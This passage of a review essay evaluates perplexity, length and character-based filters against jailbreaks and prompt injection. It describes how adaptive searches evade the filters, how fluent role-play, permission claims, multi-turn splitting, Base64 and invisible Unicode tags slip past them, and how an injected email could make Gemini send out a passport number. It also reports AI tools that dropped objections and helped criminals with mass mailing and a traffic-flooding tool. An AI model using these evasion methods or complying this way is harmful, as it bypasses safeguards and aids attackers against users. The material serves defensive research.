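Because the filter counts word pairs, anyone can look up which pairs gave a prompt its score. Boreiko and colleagues ranked every pair by how often it occurs in their data and checked which ones the successful attacks used.

On Llama2-7b, the original PRS attack relied heavily on pairs that never occur in the trillion tokens. The adapted attack rarely used them and chose more common pairs, which brought it closer to ordinary instructions. Its success rate fell by only about a quarter, so the attack could usually succeed without the rare pairs. They were a by-product of a search that was not designed to avoid them, like the faint marks that made altered images of digits detectable.

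On Llama3.1-8b, even the original attack used fairly common word pairs. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that Meta may have trained this newer model to resist gibberish, which would push successful attacks towards more natural text even without a filter. This may also be why the attack lost so little by adapting to the filter on this model. The filter still caught all the original attack's prompts, because a single failing window is enough to flag a prompt.

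The attacks also used word pairs from different kinds of text. Adapted GCG, when run against Llama2-7b, used far more pairs typical of Reddit than the data as a whole contains, while adapted PRS stayed close to the overall mix. Both attacks used pairs from computer code against most of the six models examined this way. Programmers often send code to chatbots, so a filter that treated those pairs as suspicious would flag their prompts too.

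The suffixes that passed the word-pair filter still didn't read like normal prose. The median word-pair perplexity of the PRS suffixes on Llama2-7b fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just under that filter's threshold. Their median perplexity under Llama2-7b itself fell from about 784,000 to 56,000, still more than ten times the windowed filter's threshold of 5,000. Prompts adapted to one filter would therefore mostly have failed the other. Running both would catch an attacker who had prepared for only one, but the attack on windowed perplexity shows that attackers can adapt to that filter too, although doing so is the most demanding part of evading both.

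### Newer models and newer attacks

The ten models were small, and the newest dated from 2024. The attacker also had access that someone attacking a commercial chatbot may lack. PRS needs the probabilities that the model assigns to its next token, and GCG needs the model's internal calculations. An outsider would also have to guess the filter's threshold. The transfer experiment partly addresses the access problem because it used prompts built on a small open model against commercial ones, but the attacker still knew the filter.

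Later work mostly supports the main result, although it uses other filters and attacks. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a search-based attack on 40 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. A revised version includes models released in 2026. With no filter and no limit on the search, the attack succeeded on every request and every model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B took the longest to break, at an average of 65 rounds of search, compared with about 14 across all the models.

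Xiu and colleagues then added a windowed perplexity filter, on Llama-3-8B only, with a threshold set to pass 99% of clean text. GCG never succeeded against this filter, and the success rate of an older attack that favours fluent text fell from 35% to 26%. The new attack still succeeded 87% of the time, down from 100%, even though the threshold allows ten times as many false alarms as the one Boreiko and colleagues used in their main tests. The new attack finds short suffixes that read as ordinary phrases, so it can stay fluent with little loss of success.

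Later results contradict the finding that fluent attacks are weaker. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) reports that PAIR succeeded 57% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B and that TAP, a more elaborate attack of the same kind, succeeded 76% of the time. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a fluent attack that succeeded 96–98% of the time on two Qwen3 models and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A perplexity filter changed none of these rates, and none of the attacks had to be modified to evade it.

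PAIR's average of 13% in the tests by Boreiko and colleagues probably depends heavily on their set-up. On Vicuna-13B, PAIR succeeded 19% of the time in their tests and 66% of the time in *LatentBreak*, which also used requests from HarmBench. Boreiko and colleagues gave every model a system prompt designed for safety, which may have done more to stop PAIR than any filter did, while *LatentBreak* used each model's default system prompt.

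*LatentBreak* also contains the main evidence that a perplexity filter can make attacks of this type less successful. At a threshold that flagged three of 600 harmless prompts (0.5%), its windowed filter cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna-13B from 66% to 19% and TAP's from 70% to 15%. Both attacks produce prompts several times longer than the original request, and a longer prompt is more likely to contain an improbable stretch. But neither attack was adapted to the filter, and the success rate of *LatentBreak*'s own attack, which keeps the prompt short, fell only from 75% to 67% on the same model.

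## Jailbreaks written in ordinary language

Attackers had to search for less strange suffixes to get past the word-pair filter. A fluent jailbreak already reads like ordinary text. Someone who puts a forbidden request in a story, or claims to have permission, can pass a perplexity filter without knowing that it exists.

### Why ordinary prose passes

A perplexity filter has to let ordinary prose through, so it also lets fluent jailbreaks through. These jailbreaks work because of what they mean, for example by presenting the question as one that a character in a story would answer.

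Even naming a dangerous subject hardly changes a prompt's perplexity. Suppose a story has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.05 except one that names something dangerous and has a probability of 0.001. That token raises the perplexity of the whole prompt from 20 to 20.4. In a ten-token window that includes it, the perplexity is about 30, still far below a cut-off such as 1,000. A rare surname with the same probability would raise the perplexity just as much.

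Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested directly whether attackers have to adapt fluent jailbreaks to a perplexity filter. They ran eight searches for fluent prompts that would make Vicuna comply with 100 harmful requests. One search faced no defence, and the others each faced one of seven defences, including a windowed perplexity filter. They then ran all 800 resulting prompts through every defence. The filter, set to flag 1% of ordinary instructions, flagged none of the 800, although seven of the eight searches had ignored it. About 74% of the prompts drew a harmful answer. The same filter flagged all 100 prompts that carried an optimised suffix. (The searches all drew on the same small pool of framing sentences, so the 800 prompts are far from independent.)

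Jailbreaks that people share online pass just as easily. In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) ran a perplexity filter on 1,000 of them, and all passed. So did every prompt from seven other attacks and 62% of GCG prompts. They set a lenient threshold, the highest perplexity of any request in a standard list of harmful requests, much as Jain and colleagues did in 2023. That probably explains the GCG suffixes that passed. It is unlikely to be the main reason the fluent prompts passed, because Alotaibi and Ahmed's filter caught every suffix but still missed fluent prompts.

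Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because fluent attacks can be more predictable than the prompts that users type. *AutoDAN* (2023) describes an algorithm that produces readable suffixes. (It is not the algorithm of the same name that Boreiko and colleagues tested.) The suffixes had a perplexity of 12, while the median for more than 20,000 real user prompts was 126. A filter would have had to flag over 90% of the real prompts to bring the attack's success rate below 60%. In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025), machine-written attacks had about the same perplexity as ordinary chat prompts. A lower threshold would first block innocent prompts with high perplexity, which can include technical documentation and specialist jargon, as Alshaalan and Rodrigues note.

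### An audit of 100 public jailbreaks

In 2023, Alon and Kamfonas's classifier missed all 23 handwritten jailbreaks in its test. Pratap and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026 with 100 jailbreaks, some their own and the rest from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, Discord, GitHub and academic papers. The prompts used methods such as role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios. The team tried each prompt on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and applied a perplexity filter at five thresholds, which gave 3,000 records. The filter detected no attacks, and 346 of the records were successful jailbreaks.

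Both numbers include results for the same conversations at five thresholds, so they overstate the amount of evidence. A prompt that scores below the lowest threshold also scores below the other four, so the other four add no information once the lowest has missed it. That leaves at most 600 separate tests of the filter, and only 100 if a single model computed all the scores. If 100 independent tests produce no detections, the true detection rate could still be as high as 3% (with 95% confidence), which would be nearly as useless as zero. The 346 successes average about 69 per threshold, out of 600 conversations.

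Three quarters of the successes came from one model, Granite 4.1.

| Model | Attack success rate, no defence | Attack success rate, with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 52% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 11% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 1.2% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% |

Four of the six models refused every prompt even without a defence, so the attacks the filter missed made little difference for them. The same models were less safe when an attacker spread a request over four turns. Even with a conversation monitor in place, these attacks succeeded 5% of the time on OLMo and 76% on DeepSeek-R1.

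A filter that never flags anything can't change how often a model complies, but in the table Phi-4's compliance rate fell by more than half and Gemma's rose from zero. Some of this may be random variation in the models' answers or in the automatic judge's verdicts.

Another possible cause is the handling of 803 records, 27% of the total, that "get filtered through the token-ratio heuristic" without any score above the threshold. Pratap and colleagues don't explain what happened to these prompts. If the heuristic blocked them, the defence stopped about a quarter of the attacks and the headline figure of zero detections is misleading. If it only sorted them, the figure is correct. Blocking could explain why Phi-4's rate fell, but not why Gemma's rose. Either way, the defence stopped none of the 346 successful jailbreaks.

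The audit's detector compared a ratio with thresholds between 2 and 10, using a ten-token window, whereas Alon and Kamfonas's 2023 classifier used the whole prompt's perplexity and length. The audit therefore doesn't measure exactly how their classifier would have performed, but the other tests of fluent prompts suggest that it would also have missed most of these.

The choice of prompts also made zero detections likely, because Pratap and colleagues define the attacks they study as fluent text with ordinary perplexity. Their finding that such prompts circulate publicly and still work on some models released in 2026 is more informative than the lack of detections.

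They go further and conclude that the attacks score below the average innocent prompt, so no threshold could catch them without blocking most innocent users. The audit can't establish this because it didn't run the filter on innocent prompts. The *AutoDAN* result shows only that attacks can score this low.

The filter caught none of the jailbreaks in this audit, even though the attackers didn't adapt to it. Adaptive attackers couldn't have lowered the detection rate, so leaving them out isn't a serious weakness of the audit.

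### Instructions hidden in an email

Google tested a perplexity filter on indirect prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in material a model reads on a user's behalf. The tests used both readable and unreadable text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Gemini to summarise recent emails. One email is from an attacker and contains instructions to send the attacker the user's private information.

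A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get an answer that the model should refuse. An indirect injection attacks the user instead, and may only make the model do an ordinary task, such as sending an email. The two problems are nearly the same for a perplexity filter, except that it checks for injections by scoring the retrieved email instead of the user's prompt.

The filter was tested against three attack algorithms, which generate instructions meant to make Gemini send out a passport number. Beam Search produces unreadable strings, while Actor Critic and TAP produce readable instructions. The table shows detection rates at a threshold that flags at most 1% of innocent emails. The success rates are for the best set of instructions each algorithm found.

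| Attack | Text | Success with no defence, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Success with no defence, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Detected, Flash | Detected, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | Unreadable | 84% | 99% | 75% | 69% |
| Actor Critic | Readable | 98% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | Readable | 82% | 88% | 0% | 0% |

The filter did best on Beam Search strings that the attacker built on Gemma 2, an open Google model, and then used against Gemini 1.5 Pro. It caught 90% of them, at a false-positive rate of about 0.6%.

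The readable attacks succeeded about as often as the unreadable ones, so an attacker who switched from Beam Search to Actor Critic would have avoided the filter completely with almost no drop in success rate. Making attacks fluent can lower their success rate more than this, as the weak fluent attacks in Boreiko and colleagues' tests showed.

The detection rates for Beam Search are imprecise because they seem to come from very few examples. The rate for Gemini 1.5 Pro is exactly 68.75%, or 11 out of 16. In a separate comparison of window lengths, the best window caught 81% of attacks with no false positives and 90.5% with a false-positive rate of 0.5%, which is consistent with catching 17 and 19 attacks out of 21.

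These rates are also probably too high for an attacker who knows about the filter, since Shi and colleagues didn't adapt the attacks to it. This doesn't affect the rates for readable text, which are already zero.

The false-positive rate is harder to trust. The innocent emails in the test were 1,000 spam messages, which may be unlike the rest of an inbox. Since code often has high perplexity, the filter might flag far more than 1% of a programmer's email. The test also used early versions of Gemini 1.5, which Google has since replaced. That matters more for the success rates than for the filter, which would have the same trouble detecting readable attacks on a newer model.

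### What criminals typed

Laboratory tests show which attacks can pass a filter, but not which ones criminals use. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published some evidence on this from prompt logs that AI tools had left on the computers of people Talos considered malicious. The tools included Gemini and the coding assistants Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

Talos found that people most often told the model they had permission to do what they asked. Many claimed to own the systems they were targeting. Others described the work as part of a hacking competition or a bug bounty, a programme in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws. Another common method was to split a project over several sessions or files so that no single request looked harmful. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or similar tricks.

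In one case, a bulk-mail operator asked a model to help send messages to tens of millions of addresses. The model first described the plan as close to phishing, but dropped the objection after the operator claimed that the recipients were former users of his website, even though the dataset names suggested otherwise. In another case, a toolkit called Hephaestus divided attacks into narrow tasks for more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had the whole plan. Talos found little or no sign that the models had objected.

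Some models refused. One repeatedly challenged a man who was building a tool to flood websites with traffic, but only after it had written the basic version. Another refused to look for flaws in an app, so the attacker switched to a model without safety restrictions, which did the work.

Talos didn't measure the perplexity of these prompts. But a claim of permission is an ordinary sentence, and each part of a split project can look like an ordinary programming request. A perplexity filter might well flag some of these sessions because they contain code, but it would flag honest programmers' sessions for the same reason.

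The logs show that simple, readable methods worked on widely used AI tools in real criminal projects. Talos doesn't report how many logs it collected, how many attackers they came from or what share of requests the models refused, so nobody can calculate from the logs how common these methods are or how often they work.

The sample is also biased. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the attackers exposed the logs online through security mistakes. More careful attackers are probably underrepresented, and they may be more likely to use technical methods such as optimised suffixes. Attackers who gave up after a few refusals would have left shorter logs, which could make the models look more compliant than they were. Because the logs come mainly from coding tools, they provide little evidence about people who ask a chatbot for help with, say, a biological weapon.

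The absence of encoding tricks is also weaker evidence than it seems. Even if Talos had sampled 100 attackers at random and found none using such tricks, up to 3% of all attackers could still be using them. That group could do a lot of damage, particularly if they shared their methods.

Some people in the sample may not have been attackers. Talos says it was difficult to tell whether some were doing security work for a client or had invented the client to persuade the model. If a real client had given permission, the prompt wasn't a jailbreak.

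### Whether readable attacks are easier to stop

A defender could still want a perplexity filter even though it misses fluent jailbreaks. If the filter blocks optimised suffixes, attackers have to write readable text, and a second safeguard that evaluates meaning can be used to catch those jailbreaks.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's results partly support this. One of their seven defences was a guard model, a language model trained to recognise harmful prompts and answers. It flagged 96 of 100 fluent prompts that the perplexity filter had missed, and cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. The perplexity filter did no measurable harm to innocent users, since Vicuna failed to answer 8 of 100 harmless test prompts with or without it.

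But the guard model flagged 98 of 100 prompts with an optimised suffix, so it didn't need the filter to force attackers into readable text. A suffix leaves the harmful request in plain words at the start of the prompt, where a guard model can detect it. Google found something similar when it prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to check its own input for an injected instruction. Gemini detected every Beam Search and Actor Critic attack and 99% of the TAP attacks, so the unreadable strings were no harder to detect than the readable ones.

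A perplexity filter would be more useful against an attacker who optimises gibberish to fool the guard model as well as the chatbot. It would rule out most of the strings that the attacker's search might find, at least until the attacker adapted to the filter as well. Alotaibi and Ahmed's figure of 98 doesn't cover this case, because it comes from a single ready-made suffix. This is probably the best reason to combine the filter with the guard model, but these tests don't measure how much it helps.

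A person or a guard model also may not be able to make sense of a prompt with low perplexity. *FLRT* (2024) describes optimised prompts that a language model could predict easily but that looked like nonsense to people. One had a perplexity of 17.6, lower than much ordinary writing. The search was much less likely to find such prompts when it required low perplexity under two or three models at once. A defender could likewise score each prompt with several models, though this would take more computation.

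Attackers can hide a request's purpose better in readable text than with a suffix, which is the more serious difficulty. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried an attack in which a language model reads the chatbot's reply and rewrites the request. The guard model only reduced its success rate from 22% to 19%. This attack tried about a thirtieth as many prompts as the other fluent attack, which had succeeded just 3% of the time against the same guard. A filter that deters attackers from using suffixes could therefore lead them to the prompts that a guard model is worst at recognising.

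Splitting a harmful request over several turns also makes it harder to detect. Wang and colleagues tested several guards that judge the meaning of a prompt before the model answers. Depending on the guard, between 0% and 56% of the shared jailbreaks got through, compared with between 70% and nearly 100% for one set of multi-turn attacks.

Claims of permission raise a different problem because a guard model can interpret them correctly but cannot verify them from the prompt alone. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that models are "in a tough spot" because they have to help people who look for security flaws for a living. In some of the logs, the model would not continue without a link to a bug bounty programme or a written agreement. Either would be evidence from outside the prompt, similar to the information an email provider uses to check where a message came from as well as what it says.

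## NVIDIA's length and perplexity rules and the cost of false alarms

Perplexity filters let fluent jailbreaks through because they treat predictable text as harmless. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software library for adding safety checks to a language model, has one rule that instead flags long, predictable prompts and another that flags gibberish at the beginning or end of a prompt. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* documentation gives error rates for both rules, which can be used to estimate how many innocent people a service would inconvenience for each attack it caught.

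### Two rules with opposite targets

The first rule calculates

score = length of the prompt / perplexity of the prompt

and flags any prompt that scores above 89.79. At a perplexity of 20, a prompt reaches this threshold at a length of about 1,800. (NVIDIA doesn't give the unit. If it is characters, that is roughly 300 words.) A prompt with a perplexity of 1,000, typical of an optimised suffix, would have to be about 90,000 long. The rule therefore ignores most gibberish and catches long role-plays and similar fluent jailbreaks.

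In NVIDIA's tests, it caught 31.19% of jailbreaks and flagged 7.44% of other prompts. The test data came from AdvBench, ToxicChat (real chatbot prompts) and JailbreakChat (jailbreaks), plus 1,000 ordinary instructions from Dolly.

The threshold is the jailbreaks' average score, which a few very high scores pull up. NVIDIA's summary of the scores shows what would happen at other thresholds.

| Score | Jailbreaks | Other prompts |
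|---|---|---|
| A quarter score below | 12.90 | 0.46 |
| Half score below | 47.32 | 2.40 |
| Three quarters score below | 116.94 | 18.78 |
| Highest | 1,380.55 | 3,418.62 |

Lowering the threshold to 18.78 would flag a quarter of the non-jailbreak prompts and still miss more than a quarter of the jailbreaks. Raising it can't isolate the jailbreaks either, because a non-jailbreak prompt had the highest score.

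The second rule applies to prompts with more than 20 words. It computes perplexity separately for the beginning and end of the prompt, and flags the prompt if either value exceeds 1,845.65. Like windowed perplexity, this prevents ordinary text from diluting a suffix's perplexity. The rule caught 49 of 50 GCG attacks and flagged 0.04% of other prompts.

NVIDIA set this threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among the same 50 attacks, so the 49 detections follow from the choice of threshold. This inflates the result only slightly. If a new attack comes from the same process as the first 50, the chance that it scores below the second-lowest of them is 2 in 51, or about 4%. Allowing for the small sample, the rule would probably miss no more than 9% of such attacks (with 95% confidence).

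Attackers who change their process are a bigger problem. NVIDIA publishes the rules, the default thresholds and the name of the model that computes perplexity, GPT-2 Large, so attackers have full knowledge of the detector if an operator keeps the defaults. NVIDIA reports no tests against attackers who adapt.

Even together, the two rules let a wide range of prompts through. If length means characters, a prompt of 3,000 characters, or about 500 words, passes both as long as its perplexity stays between about 33 and 1,846 throughout. Plenty of ordinary writing falls in that range, and a fluent jailbreak can too.

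### What a flag is worth

The precision of a detector follows from its two error rates and the base rate:

precision = b × D / [b × D + (1 − b) × F]

where b is the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, and one in 1,000 is an attack.

| Rule and type of attack | Attacks caught | Innocent prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
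| Length divided by perplexity, attacks like those in NVIDIA's data | 312 | about 74,000 | 0.4% |
| Prefix and suffix perplexity, all 1,000 attacks use GCG | 980 | about 400 | 71% |
| Prefix and suffix perplexity, ten attacks use GCG | 10 | about 400 | 2% |

A flag multiplies the odds that a prompt is an attack by D/F. For the first rule this factor is about 4, so a flagged prompt is still almost certainly not an attack. Nearly one prompt in five would have to be an attack for half of this rule's flags to be correct.

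If every attack uses GCG, a flag from the second rule multiplies the odds of an attack by 2,450. But the 71% precision depends on a false-positive rate of 0.04%, which probably represents only four or five false alarms, since ToxicChat and the Dolly sample together contain about 11,000 prompts. If the test set was about that size, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.1%, which would put the precision between about 50% and 90%.

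People who judge a detector by its error rates and forget how rare attacks are commit the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this to computer intrusion detection. Its hypothetical network produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. A detector that catches every intrusion can still flag only about one innocent record in 100,000 if two thirds of its alarms are to be real.

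The detection rate affects precision much less than the false alarm rate does. In Axelsson's example, reducing the detection rate from 100% to 70% lowers precision only from 66% to 58%. If NVIDIA's first rule caught every attack without raising any more false alarms, its precision would rise only from 0.4% to 1.3%.

Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring alarms if half of them were false. His evidence came from studies of people running power stations, factories and ships, because nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection. With the first rule's figures, staff would look through about 240 flagged prompts to find one attack.

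Detectors that don't use perplexity have this problem too. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a language model to detect prompt injections. Its precision was 89% when one input in ten was an attack, and 7% when one in 1,000 was. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.88. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it raised 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. When 0.1% were attacks, its precision was 0.4%, the same as for NVIDIA's first rule.

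### How common attacks are

The rate of one attack in 1,000 prompts is only an illustration, and good measurements are scarce. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled 10,166 prompts that people had typed into a public demonstration of Vicuna during two weeks in spring 2023, and classed 1.75% as jailbreaks, meaning deliberate attempts to trick the model into producing toxic text. At that rate, the precision of NVIDIA's first rule would be about 7%.

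That rate is probably too high for most services. The demonstration was new and anonymous, so it may have attracted people who wanted to see what they could get away with. Lin and colleagues also studied only toxic content, which is a small part of what attackers might want.

A more recent figure comes from Anthropic, which ran a detector for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the detector flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of these were presumably false alarms, so the attacks it detected made up at most one query in 2,000. The total share of attacks would also include any it missed and any with other aims.

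The share of attacks that use GCG is even less certain, though it is probably small among ordinary users. Lin and colleagues collected their prompts before GCG became public. *WildChat* (2024), a study of a million conversations with ChatGPT, found that many jailbreaks were exact copies of ones circulating online. The criminals in Talos's logs mostly claimed to have permission. The second rule's precision is therefore probably closer to the table's 2% than to its 71%. If only one attack in 1,000 used GCG, it would be about 0.2%.

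Because operators rarely know their base rate, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible rates. It also suggests checking only at points where an attack could do serious harm, such as before a large bank transfer, since attacks may be more common there. A chatbot company could similarly apply a strict rule only to prompts about dangerous subjects, but it would first need a way to identify those prompts.

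### Length as a warning sign

Length is the simplest surface statistic, and one kind of jailbreak really does depend on it. Anil and colleagues described many-shot jailbreaking in 2024. The attacker fills a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and the model continues the pattern. As *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) explains, its effectiveness follows a power law:

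−log P(harmful answer) ≈ C × n^(−α)

where n is the number of examples, and C and α are constants fitted to the model and the type of attack. Take an invented case in which α is 0.5 and the harmful answer starts with a probability of 0.01%. Four times as many examples halve the left-hand side and raise the probability to 1%. Sixteen times as many raise it to 10%. An attacker who can send only short prompts can't get far along this curve, so a limit on length would be an effective defence against this particular attack.

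Such a limit would now block a lot of normal work. *State of AI* (2026) studied usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, and found that the average combined length of a request and its answer grew from under 2,000 tokens in late 2023 to over 5,400 in late 2025. Programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones. Programmers send whole files to a model, and AI agents keep adding the results of earlier steps to their prompts.

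Defenders also need a length limit less because they can check the model's output instead. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that scanning the output with a detector as it is generated mitigates many-shot jailbreaking, regardless of prompt length.

For other jailbreaks, length is a weak signal. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) compared jailbreaks with normal conversations in a sample of about 104,000, drawn from more than two million. Length separated the two groups better than any other measure, but the difference was equivalent to an AUROC of only 0.60. The difference in predictability, measured with a small language model, was negligible.

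Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's text and the model's answer as toxic, whatever the user intended. This definition would include a user who exchanged insults with a chatbot but might miss one who politely obtained instructions for a weapon. Their results are therefore better evidence about toxic conversations than about jailbreaks, though the small difference in length is consistent with the heavy overlap in NVIDIA's scores.

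Longer prompts also make NVIDIA's first rule less useful, because the rule's score rises with length but perplexity does not. If length is measured in characters, the rule flags any 20,000-character report with a perplexity below about 220, which must include nearly all plain English reports. When NVIDIA inspected the false positives by hand, it found some mislabelled jailbreaks but also many prompts that resembled system prompts, which are often long. NVIDIA considers the rule generally safe for simple question answering, but the false-positive rate could be far above 7.44% in a service that handles documents or runs agents.

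### Counting and checking characters

Some detectors check characters instead of words. They can measure the share of symbols in a prompt, or search for encoded text or invisible characters.

A prompt with a high share of symbols may be gibberish, but it may also be code. In the line `if (x[i] > 0) { y[i] = x[i]; }`, 13 of the 22 non-space characters (59%) are symbols. The same instruction in English, "Copy each positive value of x into y.", is 3% symbols. A threshold high enough to allow the code is unlikely to catch an optimised suffix made mostly of words and fragments of words.

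Checks for encoded text have a stronger justification, since encoding can defeat detectors that rely on meaning. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested a guard model on 100 harmful requests. The model caught 72% of them in plain English but 12% in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Base64 produces long unbroken strings that are easy to find without decoding them. But such strings also occur in emails, web pages and software, so blocking every prompt that contains one would cause many false alarms.

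A defender can instead decode the text and judge the result. *DecipherGuard* (2025) describes a guard model with a deciphering step. The model caught 92% of jailbreaks, compared with 58% for the best of the other guards tested, and its largest gains were on disguised requests. With this approach, the character check only has to detect text that needs decoding, and a false alarm only delays the user briefly. An attacker can still invent a code that the defender's software can't decode.

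Invisible characters give the clearest signal. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes a block of "tag" characters that most screens don't display but language models can read. An attacker can use them to hide instructions in an email that looks harmless to its recipient. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* recommends checking for characters in that block and deleting them. The deletion has to be repeated until the text stops changing, because in some programming languages removing one hidden character can create another.

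Attackers can't hide text this way without tag characters, whereas a jailbreak doesn't need high perplexity. The characters also have few innocent uses, mainly in the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales, which turn into plain black flags when the tags are removed. But the check covers only one method of hiding text, and AWS warns that attackers could split hidden characters into pieces and ask the model to reassemble them.

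Wider checks cause more false alarms. *ResumeShield* (2026), a system that looks for hidden instructions in job applications, reports all invisible formatting characters and any word that mixes Latin letters with another alphabet. Attackers use such mixtures to disguise words with look-alike letters. But Persian spelling uses one of the invisible characters, many emoji use another, and a scientist who writes "μm" for micrometre may be mixing Greek and Latin letters. *ResumeShield* limits how much several weak findings can add to an applicant's risk score, on the grounds that wrongly accusing a real candidate is itself a harm.

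### Whose prompts get flagged

An average false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups of users. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful requests that had no suffixes and ran them through their word-pair filter.

| Language | Share of requests flagged |
|---|---|
| Chinese, Korean | 0% |
| English, Japanese | 0.3% |
| Russian | 1% |
| Turkish | 17% |
| Spanish | 26% |
| German | 29% |
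| French | 38% |
| Czech, Polish | 52% |
| Hungarian | 60% |
| Finnish | 69% |

These requests were harmful, but the filter doesn't take purpose into account, so it would probably flag innocent requests in the same languages at similar rates. If 5% of a service's prompts were in German and the rest in English, then at these rates 84% of the flagged prompts would be in German.

Boreiko and colleagues built the filter from text that was nominally all English. They attribute part of the difference to how much words change form in each language. A Finnish noun has many endings, so each combination of word pieces is rare. They also point to tokenizers designed for English, which split other languages into awkward pieces. Russian also has complex word forms, yet the filter flagged only 1% of the Russian requests, so word forms alone can't explain the table.

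They describe the rejection rates as relatively low for most languages with simple word forms. The average for that group is 15.5%, but it combines rates near zero for Chinese, Japanese and Korean with rates of 26–38% for Spanish, German and French. Even with near-zero rejection rates, the filter may not work well in Chinese or Korean. The tokenizer may break those scripts into small units whose pairs are all common, and the filter might then miss gibberish too. The test included no suffixes, so it can't show whether this happens.

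NVIDIA warns that both rules are only for English and will produce "significantly more false positives" on other languages and on code, but it gives no figures for either. The reported rates of 7.44% and 0.04% therefore don't apply to an international service or a coding assistant, and programmers are among the heaviest users of language models.

Detectors that count words raise false alarms for different people, and those trying to defend against attacks are among the most likely to be flagged. Shire and Kim tested a list of suspicious keywords and phrases on 1,472 harmless prompts, mostly about security, AI instructions and related subjects. The list flagged 23% of them but caught only 3.5% of the attacks in their main test. A second detector, which adds up word weights much as early spam filters did, flagged 25% of harmless legal texts but about 1% or less of medical, financial and programming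 ones. It also gave a high attack score to a request for help writing instructions that would resist hijacking.

### Blocking a prompt or checking it again

Whether a given precision is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. Let p be the precision, H the harm that blocking one attack prevents, and C the cost of blocking one innocent prompt. Blocking flagged prompts is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or H / C > (1 − p) / p

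For NVIDIA's first rule, in the example with one attack in 1,000, H has to be at least 238 times C. That may well be true if the attacker wants help with a biological weapon, but it is very unlikely if the attacker wants a rude joke. H is also smaller than the full harm of the forbidden answer, because a blocked attacker can rewrite the prompt and try again.

A milder response reduces C. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* gives the example of phone fraud, where more false alarms are acceptable if the response is to call a customer back before a large transfer than if it is to block routine calls. According to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, operators can set the prompt-attack filter in Amazon's Bedrock service to block or only to detect, and can choose how strict it is. Detection alone doesn't stop the current prompt, but it lets an operator measure false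 alarms on real traffic before refusing anyone.

Sending flagged prompts to a better detector is often the most useful compromise. In the Anthropic system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the first stage passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second, more demanding stage, and the two together flagged 0.05%. An earlier version of Anthropic's defence had refused 0.38%. The first stage's rate is acceptable for choosing which prompts to examine more closely, but no company would accept refusing that many, about one query in 18.

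NVIDIA's first rule flags a similar share of prompts but is poorly suited to the same role, because it misses 688 of the 1,000 attacks. Suppose a second detector checks the flagged prompts, catching 90% of the attacks and wrongly flagging 1% of the innocent prompts, independently of the first rule. Of the 74,000 innocent prompts the first rule flags each day, about 740 would remain flagged, and precision would rise from 0.4% to 27%. But the combination would catch only 281 of the 1,000 attacks.

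A first stage therefore needs a high detection rate more than a low false-positive rate. When Cunningham and colleagues built an earlier two-stage version, they set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their own test collections, and accepted that about 10% of traffic would go on to the second stage. By NVIDIA's figures, the length rule would have to flag well over a quarter of harmless prompts to catch three quarters of jailbreaks. That makes it a poor way to choose which prompts reach a second stage, though it could still supplement a detector that examines every prompt.

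Unlike a refusal, a second check can also run without the user noticing. A patient attacker can use immediate refusals to find the first rule's threshold. If that rule only triggers a further check, the attacker sees just the final result and can't easily tell which detector was responsible.

Operators also have to decide what happens when a detector stops working. If NVIDIA's library can't reach the detector, it lets prompts through and logs the failure, but doesn't send the application an error. An operator who doesn't monitor the logs could lose the protection without realising it. Blocking all prompts during a failure would be safer against attackers, but it would also block every innocent user. A working detector also delays innocent users slightly. In NVIDIA's recommended set-up, a check took about a tenth of a second on average with a graphics processor and two seconds without one.

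## Detectors that read meaning or the model's internal state

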